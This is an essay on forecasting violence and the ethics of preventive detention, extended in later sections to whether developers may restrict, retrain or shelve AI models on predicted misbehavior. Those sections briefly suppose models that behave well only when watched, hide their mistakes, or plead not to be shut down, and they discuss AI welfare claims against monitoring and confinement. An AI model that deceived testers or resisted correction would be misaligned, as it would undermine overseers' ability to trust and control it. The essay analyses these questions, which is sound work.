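The U.S. Supreme Court considered this research in the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted in 1978 of murdering a police officer. Texas law allowed a death sentence only if the jury also found, beyond a reasonable doubt, "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. Two psychiatrists testified that Barefoot would, though neither had examined him. The prosecutor had asked them about a hypothetical man whose history matched Barefoot's, and one of them, James Grigson, said he was completely certain.

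In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that psychiatrists could not reliably predict long-term dangerousness and that about two out of three such predictions were wrong. It wanted courts to exclude these predictions from death-penalty hearings. The Court rejected that position and upheld Barefoot's death sentence, six to three.

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, noted that the Court had already approved the Texas law, which requires jurors to predict violence. If laypeople can do this, he argued, it makes little sense to say that psychiatrists alone cannot. Courts also relied on such predictions when they committed people to mental hospitals, so a ban on psychiatrists' predictions would call those decisions into question too. White added that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time".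 The ordinary rules of evidence let each side present relevant testimony and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it, he reasoned, and the defense could cross-examine the state's psychiatrists and call its own.

Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that testimony wrong two times out of three doesn't help a jury find the truth, and that jurors are likely to trust it anyway because it comes from a doctor. His argument about certainty seems stronger. A one-in-three chance of serious violence is much higher than most people's, so it could be worth knowing, but Grigson hadn't told the jury that the chance was one in three. Texas executed Barefoot in October 1984.

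### Prisoners taken off death row

*Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989) followed 92 other defendants whom Texas juries had found to be a continuing threat and sentenced to death, but who left death row alive between 1974 and 1988. Most had their sentences reduced after appeal courts found errors in jury selection or the admission of evidence. The study compared them with 107 people convicted of the same kind of murder whom juries had not found to be a continuing threat.

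Grigson had told several of these juries that the defendant would go on being violent even in prison. The former death-row prisoners committed 1.6 serious violent offenses per 100 inmates per year, against 2.6 in the comparison group and 11.7 in the Texas prison system as a whole. (Most of the system-wide offenses were for striking an officer.) About 90 percent of the former death-row prisoners still in prison in 1989 held trusty status, a reward for good behavior that allows a prisoner to work without an armed guard.

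Two of the 92 did kill again. Kenneth Stogsdill left prison in 1980 and committed a murder in California that resembled the one for which Texas had sentenced him to death. Noe Beltran killed a fellow gang member in prison in 1988. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had earlier overturned Beltran's death sentence because it saw too little evidence that he would be dangerous. But Grigson had also called Randall Dale Adams dangerous, and by the time the researchers wrote, Adams was widely accepted to be innocent of the original murder.

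Only 12 of the 92 had been released, so the study provides little evidence of how the group would have behaved outside prison. The jurors' predictions can also be checked against 19 other cases, in which the jury called the defendant a continuing threat but answered "no" to another question the law asked, so the defendant got a life sentence. Four of the 19 (21 percent) were later violent in prison, compared with 10 of the 85 (12 percent) whom juries had judged not to be a threat. The difference is in the direction the jurors predicted, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

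In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, and hundreds of condemned prisoners had their sentences changed to life imprisonment. Prison officials predicted serious trouble. Marquart and Sorensen (1989), in *A National Study of the Furman-Commuted Inmates*, collected records on 558 of these prisoners from 29 states and the District of Columbia. Over 15 years, the prisoners killed four fellow prisoners and two guards, but more than two-thirds committed no serious violation of prison rules. The researchers found nothing in the prisoners' age, race, record or original crime that distinguished the violent ones.

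By the late 1980s, 243 of these prisoners had been released. The 239 murderers and rapists among them had been out for a little over five years on average and had committed 12 violent crimes, including one murder and two rapes. That is about nine violent crimes per 1,000 people per year. Selective labels are a problem here too. The 1972 ruling made the whole group eligible for an ordinary life in prison, but parole boards chose whom to release, and they released very few of those who had been violent in prison.

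Other releases fit the same pattern. *Recidivism Outcomes for Early Release* (Nelson, 2026), a fact sheet that argues for such releases, cites a Pennsylvania study of 287 people who left prison after courts reconsidered life sentences they had received for crimes committed as minors. Nearly five years later, 15 of them (5 percent) had faced a new charge of any kind. Such figures are low partly because people commit fewer crimes as they get older. But *Understanding Violent-Crime Recidivism*, a review of the evidence, notes that people released after a homicide conviction may be more likely than comparable people to commit another homicide, even though they reoffend less overall than other former prisoners.

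### Clinicians and checklists

The early studies mostly counted arrests, convictions and incidents in hospital files, which miss a lot of violence. Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner measured violence more thoroughly in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (1993). In the emergency room of a large city's psychiatric hospital, they identified 357 patients whom clinicians thought might become violent. They matched each with a patient of the same sex and similar age and race who had raised no such concern. Over the next six months, they interviewed the patients and people who knew them, and checked official records.

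Of the patients who had worried the clinicians, 53 percent were violent, compared with 36 percent of the others. The clinicians did only a little better than chance. They had picked out about 60 percent of the patients who became violent and about 42 percent of those who did not. For women they did no better than chance, apparently because they greatly underestimated how often women would be violent. More than a third of the patients who had raised no concern hurt or attacked somebody within six months, which suggests that many of the "false positives" in the older studies had been violent without anyone recording it. Torrey, Stanley and colleagues describe a large American project, the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, that also interviewed patients and their relatives.

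In clinical judgment, an expert decides which facts matter in each case and how much weight to give them. A statistical instrument scores a fixed list of facts, such as age and past violence, and combines the scores by a fixed rule. Monahan's 1981 monograph, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, reported that some statistical methods had done much better than clinicians and others much worse, depending on which acts the researchers counted as violence. He thought clinicians might keep an advantage in predicting rare events that no statistical study had covered, and in emergencies for which nobody had built an instrument.

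The monograph also describes an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades, sometimes from four pieces of information and sometimes from the same four plus 18 more. With the extra information, their predictions were less accurate, but they felt more confident in them.

Later evidence favors statistical instruments, at least for the populations on which researchers have tested them. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon, 2009) combined results for 45,398 sexual offenders from 16 countries. Statistical instruments predicted sexual, violent and general reoffending better than unaided professional judgment. The accuracy of structured professional judgment, in which a clinician works through a set list of risk factors but makes the final rating personally, fell between the two.

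*Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues, pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people from 13 countries. About 24 percent of them offended over an average of roughly four years. For instruments that predict violence, the median positive predictive value was 41 percent, so in a typical sample about six in ten of the people flagged did not commit a recorded violent offense. The median negative predictive value, the share of people judged safe who did not offend, was 91 percent. For sexual offenses, the two figures were 23 and 93 percent.

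The high negative predictive values are less impressive than they look, because if only 10 percent of a group will offend, someone who labels everyone safe without assessing them will be right 90 percent of the time. Still, Fazel and colleagues concluded that the instruments were more useful for identifying low-risk people than for deciding whom to detain, and that the evidence did not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

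Ten years later, Fazel and another group of colleagues reviewed 11 instruments that courts use in sentencing, in *The Predictive Performance of Criminal Risk Assessment Tools Used at Sentencing* (2022). They found 36 validation studies with 597,665 participants. Most reported only the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an instrument gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect instrument would have an AUC of 1. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, the instruments' AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Small studies and studies co-written by an instrument's developers tended to report better results.

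An AUC measures only how well an instrument ranks people by risk. An instrument could rank everyone correctly and still assign a 60 percent risk to people whose true risk is 20 percent. To detect such errors, researchers have to check the instrument's calibration by comparing the predicted risks with the rates at which people actually offend. Most of the studies in the 2022 review reported neither calibration nor rates of false positives and false negatives.

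An instrument that predicts one outcome well can still be bad at predicting a related one. The HCR-20, a 20-item guide for structured judgments about violence, is widely used in deciding whether to release people whom courts have found not guilty by reason of insanity. It was not good at predicting which of them would return to a hospital or jail, according to Medical Xpress' *Conditional release programs often work for criminally insane* (2018). One likely reason is that most of those who returned had not committed a new crime, but had become more mentally ill or broken a condition of release, such as a ban on alcohol.

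### Does prediction fail, or does it only sort?

Many people have concluded from this record that nobody can predict violence. Others hold that forecasts can usefully sort people into higher and lower risks, but can't support a confident claim that a particular person will do something rare and terrible. We can test both views by comparing people whom forecasters flagged with people they didn't. The studies below measured violence in different ways, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

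| Forecast | Follow-up | Violent, among those flagged | Violent, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team examination of almost 600 offenders | 5 years | 35% | 8% |
| Psychiatrists' refusal to transfer the Baxstrom patients | 4 years | 20% | 6% |
| Psychiatrists' reports on unfit defendants in New York | 3 years | 14% | 16% |
| California's "potentially aggressive" label for parolees | 1 year | 0.31% | 0.28% |
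| Texas juries, for prisoners with life sentences | About 7 years | 21% | 12% |
| Emergency-room clinicians | 6 months | 53% | 36% |
| Instruments for violence, medians from the 2012 meta-analysis | Varied | 41% | 9% |

If prediction simply failed, the two columns would be about equal. Most rows show a real difference, and the modern instruments show a large one. But the columns are nearly equal in two rows, one of which covers psychiatrists whose reports New York courts almost always followed. So it isn't safe to assume that a forecast distinguishes more dangerous people from less dangerous ones at all until somebody has tested it.

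The strongest case that prediction fails comes from the Baxstrom patients. Steadman and a colleague later had data on 98 released patients, of whom 14 were violent. They found that a rule flagging patients who were under 50 and had a fairly serious criminal record identified 11 of those 14, but also flagged 25 of the 84 who were not violent. The rule therefore made 28 mistakes (25 false positives and 3 false negatives). Predicting that none of the 98 would be violent would have produced only 14.

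That comparison is correct, but it counts a needless detention and a missed assault as equally bad. It also ignores how much the rule reveals. Of the patients it flagged, 31 percent were violent, compared with 5 percent of the others. A hospital that could closely supervise only a third of its released patients would do far better to use the rule than to choose at random. (The researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the results, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse with new patients.)

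Now suppose that the same rule had to predict killings. Among the 239 murderers and rapists who came off death row in 1972 and later left prison, one killed again, or about 0.4 percent. Assume that the rule is just as good at detecting future killers as it was at detecting future assaults, and just as likely to flag everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged person would kill is

$$\frac{\tfrac{11}{14} \times 0.004}{\tfrac{11}{14} \times 0.004 + \tfrac{25}{84} \times 0.996} \approx 0.01$$

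Out of 10,000 people, the rule would flag about 31 of the 40 future killers and nearly 3,000 people who would not kill. The lower base rate alone reduces the chance that a flagged person will commit the predicted act from 31 percent to 1 percent. That is still more than double the original risk of 0.4 percent.

The rule now flags about 300 of every 1,000 harmless people. It would have to flag only about 3 for a flagged person to be as likely as not to kill, and no instrument in the reviews comes close to that. A psychiatrist who tells a jury that a man will certainly kill again is therefore claiming an accuracy that nobody has demonstrated, even if the psychiatrist is good at distinguishing more dangerous people from less dangerous ones.

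## Is it wrong to act against someone, or something, that has done nothing yet?

Many people would object to acting against someone because of a forecast, even one certain to come true, because the person has not yet done anything wrong. In *Time and Punishment* (1992), the philosopher Christopher New challenged that objection with a story about a driver, Algy, who will break the speed limit on a remote road tomorrow morning. A police officer, Ben, knows that he will. Algy offers to pay the fine if Ben issues it today. If Ben waits until after the offense, Algy will leave the country and never pay. New argued that Ben may fine him now, and that people who disagree are treating mere timing as morally important.

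Philosophers use the term "prepunishment" for punishing someone for a crime before they commit it. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* distinguishes this from preventive detention because the punisher isn't trying to stop the crime. If detention succeeds in preventing a crime, there is no crime for it to punish. Even so, some objections to prepunishment also apply to preventive detention.

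### Desert and the chance to choose otherwise

One objection is that people deserve punishment only for what they have done, so fining a man before he commits an offence would punish an innocent man. Kaiserman replies that what someone deserves can depend on the future. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before leaving. If the soldier backs out at the last minute, many people would feel that the praise was never deserved, which suggests that it wasn't only for volunteering. Kaiserman may be right, but praising someone too early does little harm, and most people would want much better grounds for imprisoning someone early.

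Saul Smilansky objects for a different reason, which is that the person can still decide not to commit the crime, and respecting them means leaving them that decision up to the last moment. Smilansky's *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) uses this to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes fix everything they do. It argues that if earlier causes fix Algy's choice and Ben can predict it perfectly, a compatibilist has no principled reason to make Ben wait. Smilansky thinks this puts compatibilism at odds with ordinary morality.

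Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replies that perfect prediction causes the problem, whatever one believes about free will. A time traveler who had watched Smith commit a crime next week would know that Smith was going to do it, even if no earlier cause made Smith do it. New replied to Smilansky that waiting for someone to change their mind is an empty gesture if we know they won't.

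That reply works only if we do know. Most people whom statistical instruments flag as likely to be violent commit no recorded violent offense, so for them the chance to behave well is worth having. Kaiserman concludes that prepunishment is not wrong in principle, but that it requires knowing beyond reasonable doubt that the crime will happen and that nobody will prevent it. Those conditions will hardly ever be met.

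Beebee also doubts that common sense forbids all punishment before any harm occurs. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and so is preparing an act of terrorism under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. Beebee suspects that people support such laws mainly because they prevent murders. But these laws apply only to people who have already done something, such as agreeing with someone to commit murder or buying chemicals for an attack, whereas a person can be assessed as dangerous before taking any such step.

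Prepunishment can also punish people whom an ordinary threat of punishment would have kept honest. Greene (2021), in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, imagines a company that lets employees collect their own pay from its vault on Fridays. On Mondays it predicts who would steal, and it fires them. Some employees would never steal if there were any risk of punishment. But by Friday the firings are over and the risk is gone, so these employees would steal, and the company therefore fires them on Monday. It gets rid of everybody who would steal if they could get away with it. Greene says that criminal punishment isn't meant to round up such people. But a developer may want to know whether an AI model behaves well only when it might get caught.

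### Between desert and disease

The law mostly avoids these puzzles by confining people either because they have committed a crime and deserve punishment, or because a mental disorder makes them dangerous and not responsible for what they do. *Neither Desert nor Disease* (Morse, 1999) examines people who fit neither description. They are dangerous but responsible, and they have either committed no crime or finished their sentence. A state that confines people only on those two grounds has to leave them free, no matter how much harm they are predicted to do.

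States have tried to close this gap by broadening the definition of disease, as Kansas did with its "mental abnormality". In a later article, *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, Morse calls the commitment of sexual predators punishment by other means. The article also considers letting the state detain dangerous people whenever that would do more good than harm. Morse finds the idea coherent but politically and practically unacceptable, and admits that detaining only people who genuinely deserve punishment or genuinely have a disease will leave the public somewhat less safe.

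### Quarantine

Most people accept quarantining a traveler with a dangerous infection, even though the traveler is sane and has done nothing to deserve it. Douglas (2019) argues in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* that people in preventive detention are similar, because they have already served any time they deserved and can usually make their own decisions.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have built a theory of criminal justice on this comparison. They deny that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment, and they justify confinement by the right to defend ourselves and others. Caruso sets strict limits on confinement in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*. The state may respond only to the danger that the person confined poses, so it couldn't lock up an innocent man to prevent a riot. It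 must use the least restrictive measure that will protect people. Detainees keep all their rights except liberty, and the state has to prove at regular intervals that they are still dangerous.

The theory allows the state to confine someone who has done nothing. Caruso's example is a man who has involuntarily taken a drug that makes him virtually certain to murder somebody within a week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to work. But Caruso would forbid detention before a crime in practically all real cases. Competent people can respond to reasons, and screening them for violent tendencies may be invasive and produces many false positives. They are therefore entitled to a "presumption of harmlessness", which Caruso takes from Jean Floud and Warren Young. The best signs of danger are also often crimes themselves, such as posting a video that announces a school shooting.

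Michael Corrado thinks these limits won't hold. He too wants a system based on the presumption that nobody deserves punishment, as Lemos explains in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, but he rejects the comparison with quarantine. Authorities don't quarantine people with HIV, he points out, because the threat of punishment is enough to make them take precautions. Caruso answers that people with HIV can prevent its spread themselves, so quarantining them would break the rule that authorities must use the least restrictive measure.

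Caruso's answer about HIV is fair, but Corrado's wider worry remains. The presumption of harmlessness protects people mainly because current predictions are poor, and a much better test would weaken that protection. Anyone who objects to confining innocent people, however good the test, will need a different theory.

### Compensation and lost immunity

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if we forbid someone to do something only because it might harm others, we must compensate them for the disadvantage. One of his examples is a person with epilepsy whom the state forbids to drive. Everyone else gets safer roads, so they should help pay for that person's transport. For people who are dangerous but have committed no crime, he imagined a fenced and guarded area with resort hotels and sports facilities. If large numbers of people tried to get in, he thought, the compensation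 would be more than adequate.

Nozick's principle would make the public pay for its own safety, which might discourage it from detaining people on weak evidence. But few voters would agree to fund the resort. Payment also doesn't settle whether the restraint was permissible. Nozick thought it was impermissible if the feared harm depended on a decision the person had not yet made.

Other writers look for something the person has done that would make restraint fair. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011), Alec Walen argues that responsible adults are entitled to a presumption that they will obey the law, which makes them immune from long-term preventive detention. A person who commits a serious enough crime can lose that presumption as part of the punishment. If they are still dangerous when their prison term ends, the state may keep holding them. This would permit something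 like Germany's preventive detention, provided the law announced the penalty before the crime, but never the detention of someone with a clean record. One weakness is that the lost presumption is supposed to be a proportionate punishment for the crime, yet the extra years depend on a forecast, so two people who committed the same crime could lose very different amounts of their lives.

Kimberly Ferzan's *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011) starts from self-defense. You may use force against an attacker because the attacker, by acting wrongfully, has lost the right to complain. Ferzan extends this to people who have formed a plan to do harm and begun to act on it. The state may interfere with them as far as is necessary and proportionate, even if they have not yet done enough to be guilty of an attempted crime. Greene gives a practical reason to wait for such a step. A man who knows he can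 be restrained for buying a gun to commit murder can avoid restraint by not buying it. Ferzan's account does not, however, permit action against a man who has a violent temper but no plan, no matter how likely he is to do harm.

### Can statistics about a group justify action against one member?

Most forecasts about people are based on how similar people behaved. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and one refuses, but the camera footage is too blurred to show who refused. A prosecutor charges one of the 100 at random. The chance that he is guilty is 99 percent, yet most people think the court shouldn't convict him. They would be much more willing to convict on the word of an eyewitness who was right only 95 percent of the time.

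Judith Jarvis Thomson's explanation, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), is that the eyewitness accuses this prisoner because she saw him attack, so what he did caused the evidence against him. The figure of 99 in 100 has no such connection with his conduct. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue that if he had been innocent, the eyewitness would probably not have accused him, but the statistics would have been almost the same. They think this matters to the law because, if courts convicted on numbers alone, a prisoner would gain nothing by staying out of an attack.

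An act that hasn't happened yet can't cause evidence, but Kaiserman suggests that the evidence and the act may share a cause. If Algy tells Ben that he means to speed, his intention produces both the statement today and the speeding tomorrow. Threats and plans are therefore evidence about the particular person. A risk score based on a man's age and neighborhood is much more like the numbers from the prison yard. His past violence falls somewhere in between, because it is his own conduct, but a statistical instrument turns it into a forecast using what other people with similar records went on to do.

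People seem to object less to acting on group statistics when nobody is being blamed. A health authority might quarantine everyone on a ship because one passenger in ten is infected. The healthy passengers lose a week or two, but nobody has accused them of anything. If the authority proposed to hold everyone for life, the same statistic would look far too weak to justify it.

Psychologists and statisticians have also argued about whether a group's rate can be precise about one member. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke (2007) examined two widely used risk instruments. They calculated a margin of error for the rate of violence in each group of people with similar scores, using a standard formula for a 95% confidence interval:

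$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group who were violent, $n$ is the number of people in it, and $z$ is 1.96. To represent a prediction about one person, Hart and his colleagues set $n$ to 1. If 40 out of 100 people were violent, the interval for the group runs from about 31 to 50 percent. With $n$ set to 1, it runs from about 4 to 92 percent. They concluded that the instruments could not estimate an individual's risk with any reasonable certainty.

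Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid rejected this method in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015). In the formula, $n$ is the number of people whose behavior produced the rate. Setting $n$ to 1 implies that the 40 percent rate came from studying one person, which is impossible because one person will either be violent or not. The 40 percent figure already expresses our uncertainty about which.

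Imrey and Dawid are right about the arithmetic, but a man belongs to many groups, and their rates can differ. The rate may be 40 percent among everyone with his score and 20 percent among those who are also over 50. Both figures can be accurate, and neither is his one true risk. A court that relies on a score therefore needs to know which facts about him are left out of it.

### Which objections apply to a model?

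Because testers can repeat a situation with the same weights, they can measure a particular model's rate of misbehavior from its own behavior alone. If it misbehaves in 30 of 10,000 runs, its rate in that situation is about 0.3 percent, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent. The evidence also has the kind of causal connection that Thomson wanted, because the weights that produced the misbehavior in the test will also produce the model's behavior after release. The forecast can still be wrong, since the test situation may differ from those that arise in use, but even then the developer will have judged the model by its own conduct.

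Many forecasts about models lack this advantage. Suppose a developer's last four models all learned to hide their mistakes, and it restricts the fifth before testing it. The developer is judging the fifth model by the other four, much as the prosecutor judged one prisoner by the others. The inference may be good enough to justify extra tests or closer monitoring. Retraining causes a similar problem, because a misbehavior rate measured before retraining describes the earlier version of the model. Developers will often have only group evidence about a hidden disposition, because they may be unable to stage the situation that would reveal it.

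Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's point about incentives applies to developers even if it doesn't apply to models. If a regulator restricts every model a company trains by a certain method, regardless of each model's test results, the company gains little by making its next model safer.

Desert hardly matters when a developer shelves a model, because the developer isn't punishing or blaming anyone. Smilansky's point about choice is harder to answer. Developers usually run language models with some randomness in how they pick each word, so a model that misbehaves in one run may behave well in the next. It can always do otherwise, but only by chance, which isn't a moral decision, and a measured rate of misbehavior already accounts for that randomness. A model that could hold back because it understood that an act was wrong would have a better claim to be given the chance. A judge can give a dangerous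 man that chance only by releasing him, but a developer could often give it to a model safely, by staging the temptation in a test where a bad choice hurts nobody.

Walen's and Ferzan's theories apply only to beings that are responsible for what they do. If a model is not responsible, it has no immunity to lose, and its past misconduct is only evidence of what it will do next, like a car's past brake failure.

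### Could restraining a model wrong the model?

*AI Welfare Risks*, a paper accepted by the journal Philosophical Studies, argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. The paper presents this as a realistic possibility under all the major theories of well-being, such as those based on pleasure and suffering or on satisfied desires. If the argument is right, limiting a model's behavior could harm it, and so could reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others.

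MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, treats the tension between AI safety and AI welfare as the sharpest idea in this literature. It credits the idea to Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025), who ask whether common safety measures would be acceptable if we used them on people. Developers confine models, watch them constantly, deceive them in tests and alter what they want. Doing this to a person would require a very good reason. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension is moderately strong and recommend looking for measures that serve both goals.

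Other people think that models have no interests. A language model learns to continue human writing, and humans often write about fear and pain. If a model produces a plea not to be shut down, it may only be continuing the text as a human writer would, so the plea is poor evidence of feeling. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living thing that has to keep its body going, which a program is not. It is also hard to say who the victim would be. The candidates include the stored weights, one running copy, and the character in a single conversation, and a conversation ends whether or not the developer shelves the weights.

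Whether AI models can be conscious or suffer is unlikely to be settled soon. MINT Lab cites estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and of 50% by 2050. Some American states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI, but denying a model legal rights doesn't establish whether it can suffer.

A model that had interests but wasn't responsible for its conduct would resemble a patient in quarantine. Its developer could restrain it before it did any harm, but would owe it the least harmful measure that worked. The measure that harms the model least might not be the one that harms customers least. Shelving the model deprives customers of the product but may do little to the model while it isn't running, whereas retraining lets customers keep the product but might replace the model's preferences. The model would also have a stronger claim than most patients to the least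 harmful measure, because its developer gave it the dangerous tendency.

If a model were responsible too, it would fall into the gap that Morse described. A prediction of misbehavior alone would not justify severe restraint, and the developer might have to wait until the model had begun to carry out a harmful plan. Waiting could be very dangerous if the model had millions of copies. Even Caruso makes an exception for the drugged man, who could kill far fewer people.

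Developers can make some choices without knowing which view is right. If two measures protect people equally well and cost the same, it makes sense to pick the one that would be easier on a model that had interests, such as keeping a shelved model's weights instead of deleting them. *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems will also protect humans, though it accepts that some conflicts remain. In those cases, a developer may harm something that can suffer if it ignores the model's interests, or endanger people to protect a program that feels nothing if it gives those interests too much weight.

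Even if models are owed nothing, acting against one on weak evidence can be unfair to people. A small firm may have built its only product on the model, and a blind man may use it to read his mail, though neither has done anything wrong. When a regulator withdraws the model to protect the public, Nozick's principle suggests that the public should help them, perhaps by paying for the move to another system. The developer could lose what it spent on training, but its claim is weaker because it chose how to train the model and how early to test it, and it would have kept the profits if the forecast had been favorable.

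## How sure must a decision-maker be?

Whether evidence is strong enough depends on what someone plans to do with it. A 15% chance of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella and a poor reason to cancel a wedding. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, treats a standard of proof as a threshold, a probability above which acting does less expected harm than holding back. (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.)

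The law professor John Kaplan derived the threshold for trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), and *The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out the algebra. The same steps work for an AI model. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $M$ the harm of missing a dangerous model, and $N$ the harm of needlessly restricting a harmless one. If the developer leaves the model alone, the expected harm is $pM$. If the developer restricts it, the expected harm is $(1-p)N$. Restriction is the better choice when

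$$pM > (1-p)N$$

Dividing both sides by $N$, and writing $R$ for $M/N$, gives $pR > 1-p$, and so

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

The threshold therefore depends only on how much worse one error is than the other. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, $R$ is 1/10 and the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Judges seldom give such a figure. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts refuse to define "reasonable doubt" but readily endorse Blackstone's ratio.

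No threshold can guarantee that a court frees ten guilty people for each innocent one it convicts, so the ratio should not be read as a target for the number of errors. As *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) explains, the mix of errors also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is. If the police charged only guilty people, a court with a 91% threshold would convict nobody innocent, though it might still acquit many of the guilty.

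### How probable, and how well proved?

The jury at an ordinary trial decides whether something happened, whereas a hearing about future danger decides whether a harm is probable enough to justify acting. The law must therefore set two thresholds, one for how probable the harm must be and one for how convincingly the state must prove that it is that probable.

A decision-maker can have clear and convincing evidence of a 15% risk. For example, a hospital with records of 100,000 operations can show beyond any reasonable doubt that 15% of its patients get an infection, even though it can't say which patients will get one.

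John Monahan and the law professor David Wexler drew this distinction in 1978. They found commitment rules that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was "likely" to do substantial harm. Jellema describes two readings of such a rule. On Monahan and Wexler's reading, the state must firmly prove the facts that put someone in a risk group, such as his age, diagnosis and criminal record. *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness* (Vars, 2012) also requires confidence in the risk estimate. For one risk-assessment instrument, Vars calculated that a court could be 90% confident that a man's chance of reoffending exceeded 50% only if the instrument estimated it at 65% or more.

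Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, calls the two-part standard a possible "sleight of hand", because a law can sound more protective than it is by demanding a very high standard of proof for a very low risk. That is a good reason to state both the standard of proof and the level of risk openly, but it doesn't show that they are the same thing.

A harder objection is that the true risk may be higher than the estimate as well as lower. If a model's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, the expected harm is the same as if the risk were known to be 15%. For a single decision that nobody can postpone or revise, Kaplan's formula uses only this average. The quality of the evidence still matters, because further testing may quickly change a poorly supported estimate, and whoever made it may have leaned towards the answer they wanted.

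A developer might not need to know the base rate exactly. In the earlier example, the flagged model's 15% risk depended on an assumed base rate of 1% dangerous models. With the same test, a flagged model's risk is above 5% as long as the base rate is at least 0.3%, but it exceeds 50% only if the base rate is more than about 5%. A developer could therefore have convincing evidence that the risk is above 5% and almost none that it is above 50%.

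### The number that detention law leaves out

*Addington* and *Salerno* both required clear and convincing evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not say in either case how probable the harm had to be. The law professor Eric Janus thinks the Court is unlikely ever to set a constitutional minimum.

American states that civilly commit sexual offenders after their prison sentences usually require that the person be "likely" to reoffend. *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (Knighton, Murrie and colleagues) compares how states interpret the word. In Iowa, it means more likely than not. Minnesota's courts require "highly likely", while California's accept a "serious and well-founded risk", which can be below 50%. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to equate "likely" with any quantifiable probability, and North Dakota's wanted to avoid "a contest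 over percentage points". Texas had not defined the word.

The researchers then questioned 153 Texas jurors who had just decided 14 of these cases. When asked whether an offender with a 1% chance of committing a new sexual crime was "likely" to do so, 54% said yes. At 15%, 82% said yes, and at 50% everyone did. The questionnaire listed the risks in ascending order, which may have drawn jurors towards the lower figures. Even so, the average sexual offender leaving a Texas prison would meet a 1% threshold, since about 3% faced a new sexual charge within roughly five years.

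A juror who thinks a missed offender is at least 99 times as bad as a needless commitment could defend the 1% figure with Kaplan's formula. But the jurors' answers also varied with the risk score of the man in their case. Among those told that his score was fairly low, 74% called a 1% chance "likely", compared with 31% of those told it was high. Knighton and colleagues suspect that some jurors wanted to commit the man and adjusted their definition of "likely" to allow it. A developer that sets its threshold after seeing a model's test results could similarly raise it to avoid acting against the model.

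Judges disagree about this number too. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), Monahan and Eric Silver asked 26 judges how likely violence must be to justify a short commitment, and the answers ranged from 1% to 56%. Vars calculated a constitutional minimum using assumptions that favored the government, and found that only one of the 20 jurisdictions with such laws required anything close to it.

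Judges agree much more about how convinced they must be. Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of his New York federal court in 1978. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) extended the survey to federal judges across the country. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts.

| Standard | Weinstein's court (range) | Federal judges, 1981 (average) | Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 (average) |
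|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Just over 50% | 55% | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 60–75% | 75% | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 76–95% | 90% | 90% |

Kaplan's formula can also be used to calculate the ratio of harms that each average implies. A 90% standard implies that a false conviction is about nine times as bad as a false acquittal, which is close to Blackstone's figure. A 75% standard implies a ratio of three to one. Few judges would accept that they reason this way, and the averages obscure some odd answers. Twenty-one of the federal judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 100%, which would make it nearly impossible to convict anyone. Some judges told McCauliff that percentages misrepresent a judgment about quality.

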